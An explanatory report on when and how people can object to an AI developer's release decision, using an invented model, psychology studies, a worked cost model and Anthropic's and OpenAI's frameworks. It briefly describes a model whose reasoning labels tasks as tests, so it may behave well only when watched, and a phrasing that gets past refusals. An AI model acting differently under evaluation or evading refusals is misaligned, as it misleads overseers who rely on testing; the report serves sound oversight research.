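# When to Challenge an AI Deployment Decision: Early, Embedded and Final Review

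## What happens between training a model and releasing it, and where can someone object?

A deployment decision, or go/no-go decision, is an AI developer's choice to release, delay, restrict or withhold a model. The choice is hard for general-purpose models, which can write, program, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. Some of those abilities would also help someone break into a network or make a weapon, and a model can behave in ways its developer never intended. Before a release, someone has to judge from the evidence whether these dangers are small enough to accept.

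Dissent is a stated objection to the decision a group is moving towards, or to the evidence for it. A developer can invite dissent before training a model, while testing it, or in the last days before launch. Few people are qualified to object and their time is limited, so it matters at which stage they can help most.

"Deployment" and "release" overlap but differ in meaning. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, uses "deployment" for putting a working system into use and "model release" for giving other people access to the underlying model. A company can also deploy a system internally, for its own staff, so it may face its first deployment decision months before the public hears of the model.

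### The stages of a release

Heron is an invented model whose developer hopes to launch it on 1 October. Real companies arrange and name the steps differently, and Bengio and colleagues note that the steps often overlap and repeat. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way to comply with the EU's AI Act, describes a generic version of much of the process from training to release. The relevant text is in the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the *Safety & Security Chapter*.

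In January the company plans Heron's size and training data, the dangers it will test for, and its capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that planning also settles how people will later measure success and how much risk they will accept. It adds that most organisations do not systematically list the ways others might misuse their systems. Suppose a staff biologist reads the plan and objects that the tests only check whether Heron knows facts about pathogens, when the more worrying ability would be coaching a beginner through laboratory work that keeps going wrong. To act on this, the company rewrites a page of the test plan and books some volunteers for the summer.

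Training starts in March with pre-training, the expensive first part, which exposes the model to vast amounts of text and other data. According to Bengio and colleagues, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers then refine the model, alternating between adjusting and testing it. The result is a set of weights, the numbers that determine how the model turns a request into an answer.

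By June, Heron is useful enough that the company's own engineers begin writing code with it, which is called internal deployment. Outsiders know little about how companies handle this stage, but the EU code covers it. Signatories promise to proceed with developing, marketing or using a model only if they find its risks acceptable, and the glossary's definition of use includes a company's own use. A security engineer objects that Heron can change files in the main code repository before anyone has tested how it behaves unsupervised. The company responds by confining Heron to an isolated copy of the repository and running some tests earlier than planned, so several teams lose a tool they had come to like.

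Capability and safety tests take place in early summer, though light checks should have been running all along. Under the EU code, developers should run these checks at preset trigger points, such as a given amount of computing power or a stage of development, and complete a full assessment at least before the model goes on the market. Some tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks. Others are red-teaming, in which people act as attackers and adapt their attempts to what they find. A tester on Heron notices that the model's written reasoning repeatedly labels a task as a test, and objects that its good behaviour there is weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. Bengio and colleagues report that this problem has become more common, and warn that a red team's failure to find a danger does not show that the danger is small. To act on the objection, the team would have to build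 more realistic tasks and run the tests again, which might take three weeks. Whether this delays the launch depends on how much slack the schedule has.

The company spends August building safeguards. It trains Heron to refuse certain requests, adds filters that screen inputs and outputs, and sets rules about who may have an account. One engineer objects that Heron still has hazardous knowledge despite these safeguards, and that the company should have kept the material out of the training data. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, cites supporting studies in which models that never saw the material resisted later tampering far better than models patched after training. But acting on the objection in full would now require pre-training Heron again, whereas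 in January it would have meant changing a data filter. A manager will probably offer an extra output screen instead, and the engineer has to decide whether that answers the objection.

In early September a small group writes the risk report, which sets out the company's evidence and reasoning about Heron's dangers. It may take the form of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. The equivalent document under the EU code must explain why the company found the risks acceptable, under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would fail, and how the company reached its decision. One of Heron's testers reads the draft and objects to the summary's claim that the model gives beginners no meaningful help, because two of the eight specialists who judged the trials thought it did. The correction takes only an hour, but it is important because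 the people who decide may read little besides the summary.

Next, a committee uses the report to recommend release with conditions. A member objects that nobody has practised a rollback, which means returning to the previous model or to narrower access. *SAGE* (2026) proposes a design for controlling high-impact AI systems in which a rollback rehearsal, a review of the remaining risk and an independent approval all come before launch. For Heron, the remedy is a two-day drill and one more condition in the recommendation.

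The chief executive makes the decision on 22 September. An outside reviewer objects that the report describes the July version of Heron, but the version about to ship has had six more weeks of post-training. If the executive agrees, the company reruns the main tests on the final version and launches late. Customers already have the date in their calendars, and the marketing department has bought advertising.

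Release can be gradual. Heron goes first to 200 business customers, and within days a support engineer objects that several have connected it to payment systems, a use that no test had included. The company can keep access limited to those 200 customers while it tests the new use.

After launch, the developer monitors the model through user feedback, incident reports, public forums and the work of outside researchers. In November, one of those researchers reports a phrasing that reliably gets past Heron's refusals and argues that the company should withdraw the model. In *Deployment Corrections* (2023), O'Brien and colleagues describe milder responses that a developer could use first or as a precaution. They distinguish five kinds of correction, which *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists: restricting particular users, limiting how often people may use the model, removing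 a capability or feature, banning certain uses, and shutting the model down entirely. A shutdown would break every product that other firms have built on Heron. O'Brien and colleagues expect that as customers come to depend on a model, they will resist corrections, along with shareholders and possibly even regulators.

### Three entry points

An entry point is the stage at which a developer invites or requires dissent. Three entry points recur in proposals and in practice, and they would come at very different times for Heron.

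The team holds an early pre-mortem in January. They assume that Heron has already been released and has done serious harm, and each person writes down why. In a post for the research organisation MITRE, McDermott (2023) recalls a project kickoff at which the psychologist Gary Klein, who owned the company, described a future in which the project had failed and asked the staff for reasons. Small choices in the set-up affect what people feel free to write. *Developing a single-session strategy for the implementation of take-home naloxone* describes a workshop for pharmacists in which the organisers offered no sample answers, to avoid steering anyone, and had participants put their own ideas on sticky notes. A pre-mortem in January could still change anything in the plan, but Heron does not exist yet, so everything the team writes is conjecture.

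An embedded challenger works inside the team from roughly June to September, while colleagues gather evidence and build safeguards. The challenger disputes the tests, the reading of the results and the wording of the report as they take shape. This person may be a devil's advocate, whom the company assigns to argue against release regardless of their own view, or an authentic dissenter, who believes Heron is unsafe. Both see raw results that outsiders will not. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues for also challenging the company's development process, structure and incentives, not only the product. For Heron, that would mean asking why the company fixed the launch date before the tests were designed.

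Late independent review happens in September, when people who did not produce the work, and do not answer to those who did, examine a nearly finished case. The US military calls a fierce version of this a murder board, a panel that tries to defeat a proposal on its merits. The reviewers see the whole argument at once, including contradictions between chapters that different people wrote. But by then the remaining choices are mostly to approve, restrict or delay the release.

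### Timing, independence and authority

Objections to a release differ in when they are made, how independent the objector is, and whether the objector can stop the release. People often confuse these properties because early objectors tend to be colleagues and late ones tend to be outsiders with formal roles. Other combinations are possible, as some of the people around Heron show.

| Objector | Timing | Independent of the team? | Can stop the release? |
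|---|---|---|---|
| Head of product, at the pre-mortem | Before training | No | Yes |
| Visiting biologist, at the same pre-mortem | Before training | Mostly; the company pays a fee | No |
| Embedded challenger | During testing | No; shares a manager with the testers | No |
| Outside reviewer of the risk report | Last two weeks | Yes | No |
| Board safety committee | Last two weeks | Partly; its members own shares | Yes |

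Reviewers can be more or less independent of the company. Under the EU code, an "independent external" party must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company and must be free from its control in reaching conclusions. The requirement for oversight inside the company is weaker. The executive who supports and monitors risk management must not also run research or product development, but still works for the company and probably holds its stock.

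Challengers also differ in how much authority they have, and most lack stop authority, the power to halt a release. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* acknowledges, for example, that organisations need not address every risk that red-teamers identify. Powers between advice and a veto include withholding a required signature, forcing a fixed delay and demanding a written answer. The EU code lists open challenge of risk decisions as a sign of a healthy risk culture, but that measure does not give any challenger the power to halt anything. A formal power may also go unused. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) proposes that auditors look for documented occasions on which the company's safety framework stopped or materially changed a decision. If Heron's developer has released nine models and can produce no such occasion, there is some reason to doubt its safety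 committee's veto, although the record would look the same if all nine models were safe.

The company behind all of these people decides for itself whether a model's risk is acceptable. Bengio and colleagues found no established mechanism for validating such a decision before release.

Interpreting the evidence requires separating a reviewer's timing, independence and power. Suppose a company replaces its embedded challenger with an outside panel in September, and the panel blocks a release. The panel came later, was more independent and may have had more power, so its success alone is not evidence for late review. A fair test of timing would hold independence and power constant, but they are almost never constant in historical cases.

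### Which releases a developer can undo

Everything in Heron's story after 1 October assumed that the company could still change its mind. It can if the model is hosted, meaning that the weights stay on computers the developer controls. Users send their requests over the internet, so every use goes through the company's systems. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what the host can therefore do: monitor usage, limit its rate, investigate abuse, revoke access, update safeguards and discontinue the model.

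Now suppose the company publishes Heron's weights for download, making it an open-weight model. The weights are a file, and any copy of it is a complete working model. Anyone with suitable hardware can run Heron without contacting the developer, train it further, remove its refusals and share the altered version. The company has none of a host's powers over downloaded copies. Sites that distribute models can take Heron down, which hinders casual misusers, but Bengio and colleagues observe that determined people can still find copies stored or re-posted elsewhere. A repaired version helps only those who choose to install it. If the November researcher is right about Heron's refusals, the company can publish a warning and ask the sites to help, but beyond that it depends on other people's defences.

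Withdrawing a hosted model doesn't fully undo its release either. It doesn't reverse harm already done, and a thief who has copied the weights keeps them. Other developers may also have used Heron's answers to train their own models, a technique called distillation, and those models stay in use after Heron is withdrawn.

A company can release a closed model's weights later, but it cannot recall them once they are public. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) concludes that this irreversibility makes every action before release more important. It also changes what an objector should ask for. If Heron is hosted, an objector can reasonably ask how it behaves with its safeguards on. If it is downloadable, Tse and colleagues want developers to first try retraining it for harm themselves, to find out what a capable stranger could extract. They would also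 set a lower threshold for dangerous capability, because no later control can make up for a mistake.

A developer can split the release decision into stages to leave room to reconsider. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Vetted security partners first examined the model in controlled settings, then Z.AI widened hosted access, and it published the full weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. On that schedule, Heron would have two go/no-go decisions, and an objection raised during the months of hosted access could still stop the release of the weights.

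## Why should the timing of an objection matter?

The biologist who objected to Heron's release in January asked for a change that would have been easy to make, but had no model to test. The outside reviewer who objected in September had solid evidence, but acting on it meant postponing the launch.

Most objections involve a trade-off between acting early and waiting for better evidence. As a release approaches, the company learns more about its model, but it also spends more, announces more and ties more people's careers to going ahead. The best time to object depends on how quickly the evidence improves compared with how quickly the company becomes less willing to act on it. The closest evidence comes from psychology experiments, mostly with students making imaginary investments, so it is at best a rough guide to what a chief executive would do.

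### Do people stick with a failing plan?

Escalation of commitment is the tendency to put more into a failing course because one has already invested in it or chosen it. Barry Staw introduced the idea in a 1976 experiment. *Escalation Bias* (Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek, 1993) describes that experiment and reports an attempt to repeat it. Students played an executive at a struggling company and gave $10 million of research money to one of its two divisions. Half were then told that, five years later, their division had recovered while the other had declined, and half were told the reverse. Everyone then split another $20 million between the divisions. Students whose choice had gone well put 46.0 per cent of the new money into it, while those whose choice had gone badly put in 64.8 per cent, or about $13 million. The tendency to favour the failing division was weaker among students who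 had inherited the first decision from someone else.

This result has replicated poorly, so it is not a strong reason to object early, before anyone at the company has a decision to defend. Armstrong and colleagues kept Staw's figures, changed the subject to advertising or product design, and ran seven comparisons with 365 students. In five of the seven, people with bad news reinvested slightly less than people with good news. Across all seven, the averages were 54.1 per cent with bad news and 55.2 per cent with good news. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, used Staw's original story with 365 other people, who put more money into whichever project looked more promising. They left out a step in which Staw's students justified their first choice in writing. That step may create the commitment, but Armstrong and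 colleagues kept it and still found no effect. The replication record for Staw's study, FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, lists one failure and one mixed result, and a preregistered attempt, *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), found partial support.

Armstrong and colleagues also point out that Staw's students had too little information to know which division was the better investment. A student who stayed with the failing one was not necessarily making a mistake.

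The wider literature is more favourable to the idea. *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy*, by Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues (2012), is a meta-analysis, which statistically combines the results of many studies, of what makes people escalate. According to Jackson, Howes and colleagues (2018), in *The Reciprocal Relationships Between Escalation, Anger, and Confidence in Investment Decisions*, it covered more than 160 studies and found strong evidence that people escalate more after spending more money and time. It also found support for several personal causes, including responsibility for the first decision, confidence, expected regret and a threat to one's ego, which was among the strongest predictors. A meta-analysis can be skewed by a bias towards publishing positive results, and this one came out before the recent replications. Still, an objector doesn't need Staw's stronger claim that people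 favour a failing project over a thriving one. Late objections are harder to make successfully if people have simply become less willing to stop.

### Being nearly finished

Money spent and work completed usually rise together, and older experiments often changed both at once. In *The Role of Project Completion Information in Resource Allocation Decisions*, Conlon and Garland (1993) varied them separately. They asked 582 business students to imagine running a company with a $10 million budget to develop a material that would scramble sonar. Across students, they varied how much of the budget the company had spent, how complete the work was, and whether a competitor's product was better or worse. Each student then said how likely they were to authorise the next $1 million.

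The amount already spent made no significant difference to the students' answers. Students who read that the project was 10 per cent complete gave an average probability of 60 per cent, while those who read that it was 90 per cent complete gave 72 per cent. In a second experiment, with 226 students and a competitor who always had the better product, the averages were 40 and 58 per cent. *Too Close to Quit* (1998) reports the same pattern among experienced bank managers, Chinese graduate students and MBA students, again with no sign of the usual sunk-cost effect.

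Other evidence gives more weight to money already spent. *A Meta-Analysis Comparing the Sunk Cost Effect for IT and Non-IT Projects* pooled 20 experiments and found that past spending had a large effect, which was stronger for information technology projects. Some of that effect may come from how close the project was to completion, since earlier experiments had told people both that $9 million of a $10 million budget was spent and that the project was 90 per cent complete. The distinction hardly matters for the timing of an objection, because spending and completion are both highest just before launch.

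Some reluctance to stop a project late is sensible. A project that is nine-tenths done needs little more money, so it can be worth finishing even after its prospects have worsened. But this reasoning covers only the cost of finishing. A dangerous model does its harm after launch, and being close to launch doesn't reduce that harm.

Late objectors can also take some hope from Conlon and Garland's first experiment. Learning that the competitor had the better product cut the average probability of continuing by 23 points, from 77 to 54 per cent, while moving from 10 to 90 per cent complete changed it by only 13. Clear bad news therefore had more influence than the wish to finish. An objector in September with a failed test is in a better position than one with a general worry, even if both face the same launch date.

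That only helps if the bad news reaches the people who decide. *The Consequences of Completion* describes three studies and reports a link between a project nearing its end and decision-makers being more willing to conceal negative information. Late reviewers depend heavily on what the team gives them, so they may see less than the amount of testing would suggest.

Repeated warnings reduce commitment, but slowly. Jackson and colleagues put 110 students in charge of a failing radar project and gave them four chances to abandon it, each after more bad news. Using a statistical model, they estimated the chance of continuing at about 98 per cent the first time and 68 per cent the fourth. The students also became less confident and angrier. The exact percentages mean little because the students had no money of their own at stake. An objector who first speaks up two weeks before launch will probably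 not get four attempts to change the decision.

One proposed remedy is to have someone other than the original decision-maker decide whether to continue. *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross's Prescriptions*, by Barton, Duchon and Dunegan, tested this inside a working organisation and found that it helped only under some conditions. Armstrong and colleagues note that the employees in that study showed no escalation on a spending decision, possibly because they were used to making such decisions. Holding people accountable for their decisions has less support. The one replication listed in FORRT's *Deescalation strategies* failed to reproduce the original benefit, even after the researchers strengthened the accountability in a second experiment.

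### When only one person knows

So far, the decision-makers have already had the bad news. In a company, only one tester may know the fact that matters, and it won't affect the decision unless the tester raises it in a meeting and the others take it into account.

Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, studied this with 228 students in groups of four. Each group chose the best of three imaginary candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points and the other two had four each. In some groups, every member read all the information. In the others, each member read all four of A's bad points but only two of A's good points, a different two for each person. Together, the four members still had all the information and could have shared it by talking.

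Of the 18 groups in which everyone read all the information, 83 per cent chose candidate A, compared with only 18 per cent of the 38 groups with divided information. Discussion mostly strengthened the views people already held. In the groups where the partial information favoured candidate B, support for B rose from 61 per cent to 75 per cent during the discussion. Afterwards, members also remembered more of the winning candidate's good points, which most of them had known from the start.

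Seven of the groups with divided information did choose A. All seven happened to begin with at least two members who already preferred A.

The tester who noticed that Heron's reasoning labelled a task as a test is in a similar position to a student holding two of A's good points. If the other people in the meeting already expect to launch, they will tend to discuss what they all know, such as the benchmark scores and the schedule. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, found this pattern in three-person groups that had to work out which of two professors was the nominee for a teaching award. The groups spent more of the discussion on shared facts than on unshared ones, but only the amount of unshared information they discussed affected the quality of their decisions.

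This is a reason to challenge early or continuously, so that individual findings are collected before people form a preference. A late review could get some of the same benefit by interviewing each tester separately before the committee meets. The problem is probably smaller among professionals than in the experiments, since a tester with an alarming result has more reason to mention it than a student has to mention a candidate's hobby. The experiments also treated A as the best candidate only because A had the most good points in total, whereas the facts about a real model differ greatly in importance.

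A better-known explanation for bad group decisions is groupthink, which the psychologist Irving Janis proposed in 1972 after studying foreign-policy failures such as the Bay of Pigs invasion. Janis argued that close-knit groups under pressure suppress doubts to protect their unity. Tests have not supported the complete theory very well. Much of the support comes from case studies, and a researcher who knows that a decision ended in disaster can easily find signs of conformity in it. Laboratory experiments give some support to the idea that a leader who announces a preference early narrows the discussion, but only weak and inconsistent support to the role of closeness, which is central to the theory.

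Stasser and Titus's experiment suggests that a group need not be close to make a poor decision. The students were put into groups at random, so they had little unity to protect, but they still missed the better candidate, A. Stasser and Titus also tested the idea, for which they cite Janis among others, that conflict brings out more information. They divided the facts so that half of a group leaned towards B and half towards C. Only 12 per cent of these groups chose A, compared with 24 per cent of the groups that all leaned towards B, a difference that could be due to chance. Disagreement between two wrong answers did not lead people to the right one. Similarly, people might argue fiercely about whether to launch Heron in October or November without ever discussing whether its safety tests mean anything.

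### A worked model

The experiments suggest that objections get harder to act on as a project nears its end, but they do not show how much harder at an AI company. The following model uses assumed numbers to illustrate which assumptions matter.

Suppose that Heron has a serious flaw, which will do 100 units of harm if nobody fixes it. Then:

Value of an objection = chance the problem is visible × chance the company acts on the objection × (harm avoided − cost of the change)

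| Entry point | Chance visible | Chance acted on | Cost of change | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.3 | 0.8 | 2 | 0.3 × 0.8 × 98 = 23.5 |
| Middle | 0.6 | 0.6 | 8 | 0.6 × 0.6 × 92 = 33.1 |
| Late | 0.9 | 0.3 | 20 | 0.9 × 0.3 × 80 = 21.6 |

Embedded challenge does best here because the challenger can see twice as many problems as someone at a pre-mortem, and colleagues are still fairly willing to listen. Early challenge would do equally well if people at a pre-mortem could foresee 42 per cent of problems instead of 30 per cent. The difference between early and late challenge is too small to mean much, since raising the chance that a late objection leads to action from 0.30 to 0.33 would reverse their order.

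If late reviewers had the authority to stop a deployment, and this raised their chance of getting action to 0.7, the value of late review would be 0.9 × 0.7 × 80, or 50.4, well above the other two. Late review is worth more than middle-stage review once its chance of getting action passes 0.46.

That comparison changes the reviewers' power but no one else's. A fair test of timing would use the same chance of action, 0.7, at every stage. Early challenge then scores 20.6, the middle 38.6 and late review 50.4. Later is better in this model because visibility triples from 0.3 to 0.9, while making a change late loses only a fifth of the benefit. The case for objecting early therefore depends mostly on the belief that companies ignore late objections. If a company could commit to acting on objections in September, it would have less reason to rely on guesses in January.

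### Using two entry points

A company can challenge a decision both early and late. With the original numbers, early challenge catches and fixes 24 per cent of serious flaws (0.3 × 0.8), and late review 27 per cent (0.9 × 0.3). How many they fix together depends on whether they catch the same flaws.

Early challenge misses 76 per cent of flaws. If late review catches flaws independently of early challenge, it misses 73 per cent of those, so together they miss 55.5 per cent and catch 44.5 per cent. If late review would have caught every flaw that early challenge catches, together they catch only 27 per cent, the same as late review alone.

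Early challenge still adds value when it overlaps with late review, because flaws cost less to fix in January. If the overlap is complete, early challenge fixes 24 per cent of flaws at a cost of 2 each, and late review fixes another 3 per cent at a cost of 20 each. Their combined value is 25.9, compared with 21.6 for late review alone and 33.1 for a single embedded challenger. If early and late successes are independent, the combined value is 39.9, which is higher than the embedded challenger's.

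Whether objections succeed independently of one another depends mostly on who raises them and what they examine. If the same manager runs the pre-mortem and chooses the late reviewers, both groups may overlook a danger that the manager finds implausible. Two groups may also fail together even when they spot different flaws, for example if the chief executive dismisses any objection that threatens the launch date.

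### False alarms

The analysis so far applies only when the flaw is real. People also object to AI models that have no serious flaw, and a company that acts on those objections pays for a change it didn't need. Early objectors will probably make this mistake more often because they have less evidence. Suppose that when a model has no serious flaw, the chance of a mistaken objection is 0.4 early, 0.2 in the middle and 0.1 late, and that the company is as likely to act on a mistaken objection as on a correct one.

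If one model in five has a serious flaw, the average value per model, after subtracting losses from false alarms, is 4.2 for early challenge, 5.9 for challenge in the middle, 3.8 for late review and 9.0 for late review with stop authority. The values are lower than before because most models now have nothing to fix, but the order is the same.

If only one model in fifty has a serious flaw, every option scores below zero, and the company would do better to hear no objections. Stop authority does worst, at about −0.4, because the company then obeys mistaken reviewers as readily as correct ones, and each late mistake carries a penalty of 20. But if a flaw would do 1,000 units of harm instead of 100, all the options become worthwhile again at the same flaw rate. People who disagree about how much power to give reviewers may therefore be disagreeing about how dangerous the models are.

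False alarms probably also make managers less likely to act on later objections, an effect the arithmetic leaves out. A manager who has delayed two launches for nothing will be harder to persuade the third time. Early false alarms cost little money but could still have this effect.

### Releases that a company cannot undo

Another assumption in the model is that anything the company misses before launch does its full harm. This is nearly true for open weights, but a company can still correct a hosted AI model after launch. If such a correction would prevent 60 of the 100 units of harm, an objection before launch prevents only 40 more.

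| | Early | Middle | Late | Late with stop authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights: objection avoids 100 | 23.5 | 33.1 | 21.6 | 50.4 |
| Hosted: objection avoids 40 | 9.1 | 11.5 | 5.4 | 12.6 |

The value of ordinary late review falls by three quarters, more than at the other stages, because a change that costs 20 is hard to justify when only 40 is at stake. Stop authority still gives the highest score, but its lead is now small. So an expensive delay in the last two weeks is easiest to defend for open weights, and a company with a hosted model has more reason to look for cheap changes earlier.

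These figures favor hosted models because they assume the company will make the correction. O'Brien and colleagues expected customers and shareholders to resist. If the company does nothing, the hosted model belongs in the top row.

### What the model leaves out

The formula's biggest omission is that it adds up harm to everyone, while the company bears the whole cost of a delay and often only part of the harm. Suppose that 15 of the 100 units of harm fall on the company, through lawsuits and lost customers. In September it would be spending 20 to save itself 15, so on purely financial grounds it should refuse, whereas in January it would be spending only 2 to save the same 15. A company could therefore turn down late objections without any escalation of commitment, and training its executives to ignore sunk costs would not help. Someone would have to change what the company stands to lose,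 or give the decision to someone outside it.

The formula also treats visibility and action as separate, although better evidence should make action more likely. The students in Conlon and Garland's study responded strongly to clear bad news. This would favour late review, because its objections can rest on test results. Concealment by the team would make late review less effective, because problems would be less visible to reviewers than to the team.

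Each objection in the model leads to a full fix or to nothing. Real companies often settle for something in between, like the extra output screen that Heron's safeguards engineer was likely to get. Such a compromise costs far less than a full fix but may leave much of the harm in place. Late objections probably end in compromise more often, because full fixes have become so expensive by then.

Finally, the model assumes that problems become visible with time, but many do so only because someone planned the right test. If the biologist had said nothing in January, the company would not have booked volunteers for the summer, and the September risk report would have contained no evidence on whether Heron can coach a beginner through laboratory work. A late reviewer could point out the gap, but filling it would take months. The chance of that danger being visible at the late review would therefore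 be much closer to 0.3 than to 0.9.

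## How do leading developers sign off a release, and where is challenge built in?

Heron's developer is invented, but real developers have published procedures for deciding whether a model is safe enough. After an international summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve AI companies issued safety frameworks, which set out how they intend to manage their models' most serious dangers. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed all twelve against 65 criteria and noted that new laws increasingly treat these frameworks as a way to hold companies to account.

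Someone planning to object to a release would check the developer's framework to find out who sees the evidence before the decision, whether an objection reaches the person deciding, and whether anyone can overrule that person. Anthropic and OpenAI differ a good deal on these points, although the chief executive is central to the decision at both.

### Anthropic's five steps

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026. Under the policy, Anthropic regularly publishes a risk report on its models, in which it has to estimate how much danger remains after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it.

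Anthropic's specialists assess the risks and write a draft. The company then asks staff, and usually trusted outsiders, to identify weak methods, gaps in the analysis and places that need more evidence. This is the best stage for critics to challenge the draft, because the argument is complete and nobody has approved it yet.

The draft and the feedback on it next go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. The writers may use comments to improve the draft, but even the comments they reject reach these two decision-makers. Heron's tester objected that two of eight specialists thought the model did help beginners. Under this rule, the chief executive would receive that objection even if the writers kept their summary as it was, but nobody would have to answer it, and a busy executive might not read it.

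The two officers decide whether the assessment is adequate and how to proceed with developing or deploying the models. They then send their decision, the report and the feedback to Anthropic's board and to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees that elects most of the directors. The board and the trust therefore ordinarily learn of the decision after it is made. A director can still object, but has to persuade the chief executive to reverse the decision, possibly after a launch date has been set.

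The fifth step is an exception. Suppose Heron could help an attacker break into hospital networks, and its developer argues that releasing it adds little danger because a rival's model can already do the same. Anthropic calls this marginal risk analysis. If it plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, both the board and the trust must explicitly approve the report. If Anthropic believes the industry as a whole is imposing a high level of risk and relies partly on such a comparison, the report must also cover how competitors' models and safeguards compare, the benefits of continuing, and what Anthropic has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

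The extra check makes sense here because, in a race, each company can point to the others, and an argument that works for one release will probably work for the next. But the policy does not assign anyone to judge whether the comparison played a "major role". When the question is whether a public report leaves out too much, the judgement of any one of the chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the trust is enough. No similar rule covers comparisons with competitors, so the two officers could call the comparison a minor consideration and keep the decision to themselves.

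### The Responsible Scaling Officer

The Responsible Scaling Officer's duties include approving relevant decisions to develop or deploy a model, based on the company's risk assessments. Read literally, this lets the officer stop a release by withholding approval. The policy does not specify what happens if the chief executive disagrees with a refusal, or whom the officer reports to. An officer who reports to the chief executive would find it harder to sustain a refusal.

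The same officer also interprets the policy, oversees the resources for carrying it out, checks major contracts against it, and receives reports of possible breaches, although staff have at least one other place to report them. The officer and the chief executive propose changes to the policy, which the board approves after consulting the trust. Proposing changes is a regular part of the job, since Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between February and July 2026.

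The practical advantage of this combination is that the officer knows the evidence and the rules better than an outsider could, and can raise a problem months before a report exists. The arrangement works less well when someone objects to the process itself. If a tester argues that Anthropic's method for measuring some danger is unsound, the officer may have approved that method and be relying on it for several models at once.

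### What governs a single launch at Anthropic

Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months rather than with each new model. Each report covers the company's models as of a chosen date, up to 30 days before publication. Under these rules, Heron's developer could publish a report on 30 September covering its models as of 1 September, launch Heron on 1 October, and publish the next report at the end of March. For those six months, customers could be using a model that had not gone through the five steps.

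Two other rules narrow this gap. The Responsible Scaling Officer must approve relevant deployment decisions whether or not a report is due. Anthropic must also publish a risk analysis when it publicly deploys a model that it considers significantly more capable than every model whose relevant risks it has already analysed in public. The relevant risks are chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and the automation of research. The analysis can appear in a system card, the document about a model's testing that Anthropic publishes alongside a release.

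The analysis for a single launch gives critics fewer formal opportunities for challenge than a risk report does. Anthropic requires a request for internal feedback, a joint decision and notice to the board only for risk reports. It does not promise that anyone outside the group preparing the launch analysis will see a draft. The company may well circulate one anyway, but a tester who was left out could not cite a rule requiring it.

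The timing is looser for internal deployment. Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis after it decides that a model in use inside the company poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than any it has analysed publicly. It may reach that conclusion well after its engineers started using the model. The security engineer who worried in June about Heron's access to the code repository would have to raise the concern with colleagues directly, because the published analysis would probably come too late.

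Anthropic's risk reports must discuss any internal deployments of especially risky models since the previous report, explain how the company made each decision, and consider whether it still looks reasonable given what is now known. This review cannot undo a bad decision, but it gives executives some reason to listen to objections and write down their answers, because they know others will reread the decision in a few months.

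At least 200 Anthropic employees also receive the full final report, and the rest of the staff with regular clearance receive a lightly edited version. Until July 2026, everyone with regular clearance received the full text. Anthropic narrowed the group because some information that mattered to the risk assessment was too sensitive to share so widely. Because these readers get the final report, most can object only after the officers have decided, when their comments are more likely to affect the next model than the current one.

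### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI reviews individual deployments. Its *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) applies to every frontier model that the company plans to release. It also applies to internal agents, meaning systems that carry out tasks by themselves, if they substantially advance what such systems can do, and to large changes in how people can use an existing model, such as publishing its weights.

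The framework tracks three kinds of ability: helping with biological and chemical weapons, attacking computer systems, and speeding up AI research. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it significantly increases an existing danger of severe harm, and Critical if it creates a new kind of danger with no ready precedent. Severe harm means killing or gravely injuring thousands of people or causing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A High model needs adequate safeguards before deployment, while a Critical model also needs them during development.

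The Safety Advisory Group examines the evidence and makes recommendations. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the post announcing this version, describes it as a group of internal safety leaders from different parts of the company. Its work begins early, because it reviews and approves the company's threat models, which describe how someone could cause severe harm with an AI system. The biologist who complained in January that Heron's tests covered facts and ignored coaching could take that complaint to such a group before anyone built the tests. The group also decides whether a model falls under the framework when that is unclear.

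Before deployment, staff run a set of automated tests and put the results in a Capabilities Report. Each test has a preset mark, and a score that reaches it suggests the model may have reached a threshold. The group reads the report and can either conclude whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for deeper work, such as expert red-teaming, laboratory studies or outside assessment. If all the scores are below their preset marks, the group may recommend no further action.

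A challenger who thinks one of those thresholds is too high should therefore say so before the results arrive. A later objection looks like an attempt to change the rules, and the people deciding have to weigh it against a report full of reassuring numbers. It is still legitimate, because OpenAI also asks for a judgement on all the evidence, including how sound the tests are, and treats any single set of results as a lower bound on what a model can do.

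When a model has crossed a threshold, a second document, the Safeguards Report, lists how severe harm could occur, the safeguards against each route to harm, how well they work, how much risk remains, and any notable limitations in the information. The Safety Advisory Group can then recommend deployment, ask for more evidence about the safeguards, or find them inadequate and propose stronger ones or a more restricted release. OpenAI wants these further requests to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". That makes the group's advice easier to accept, but it favours remedies like the extra output screen for Heron over retraining the model.

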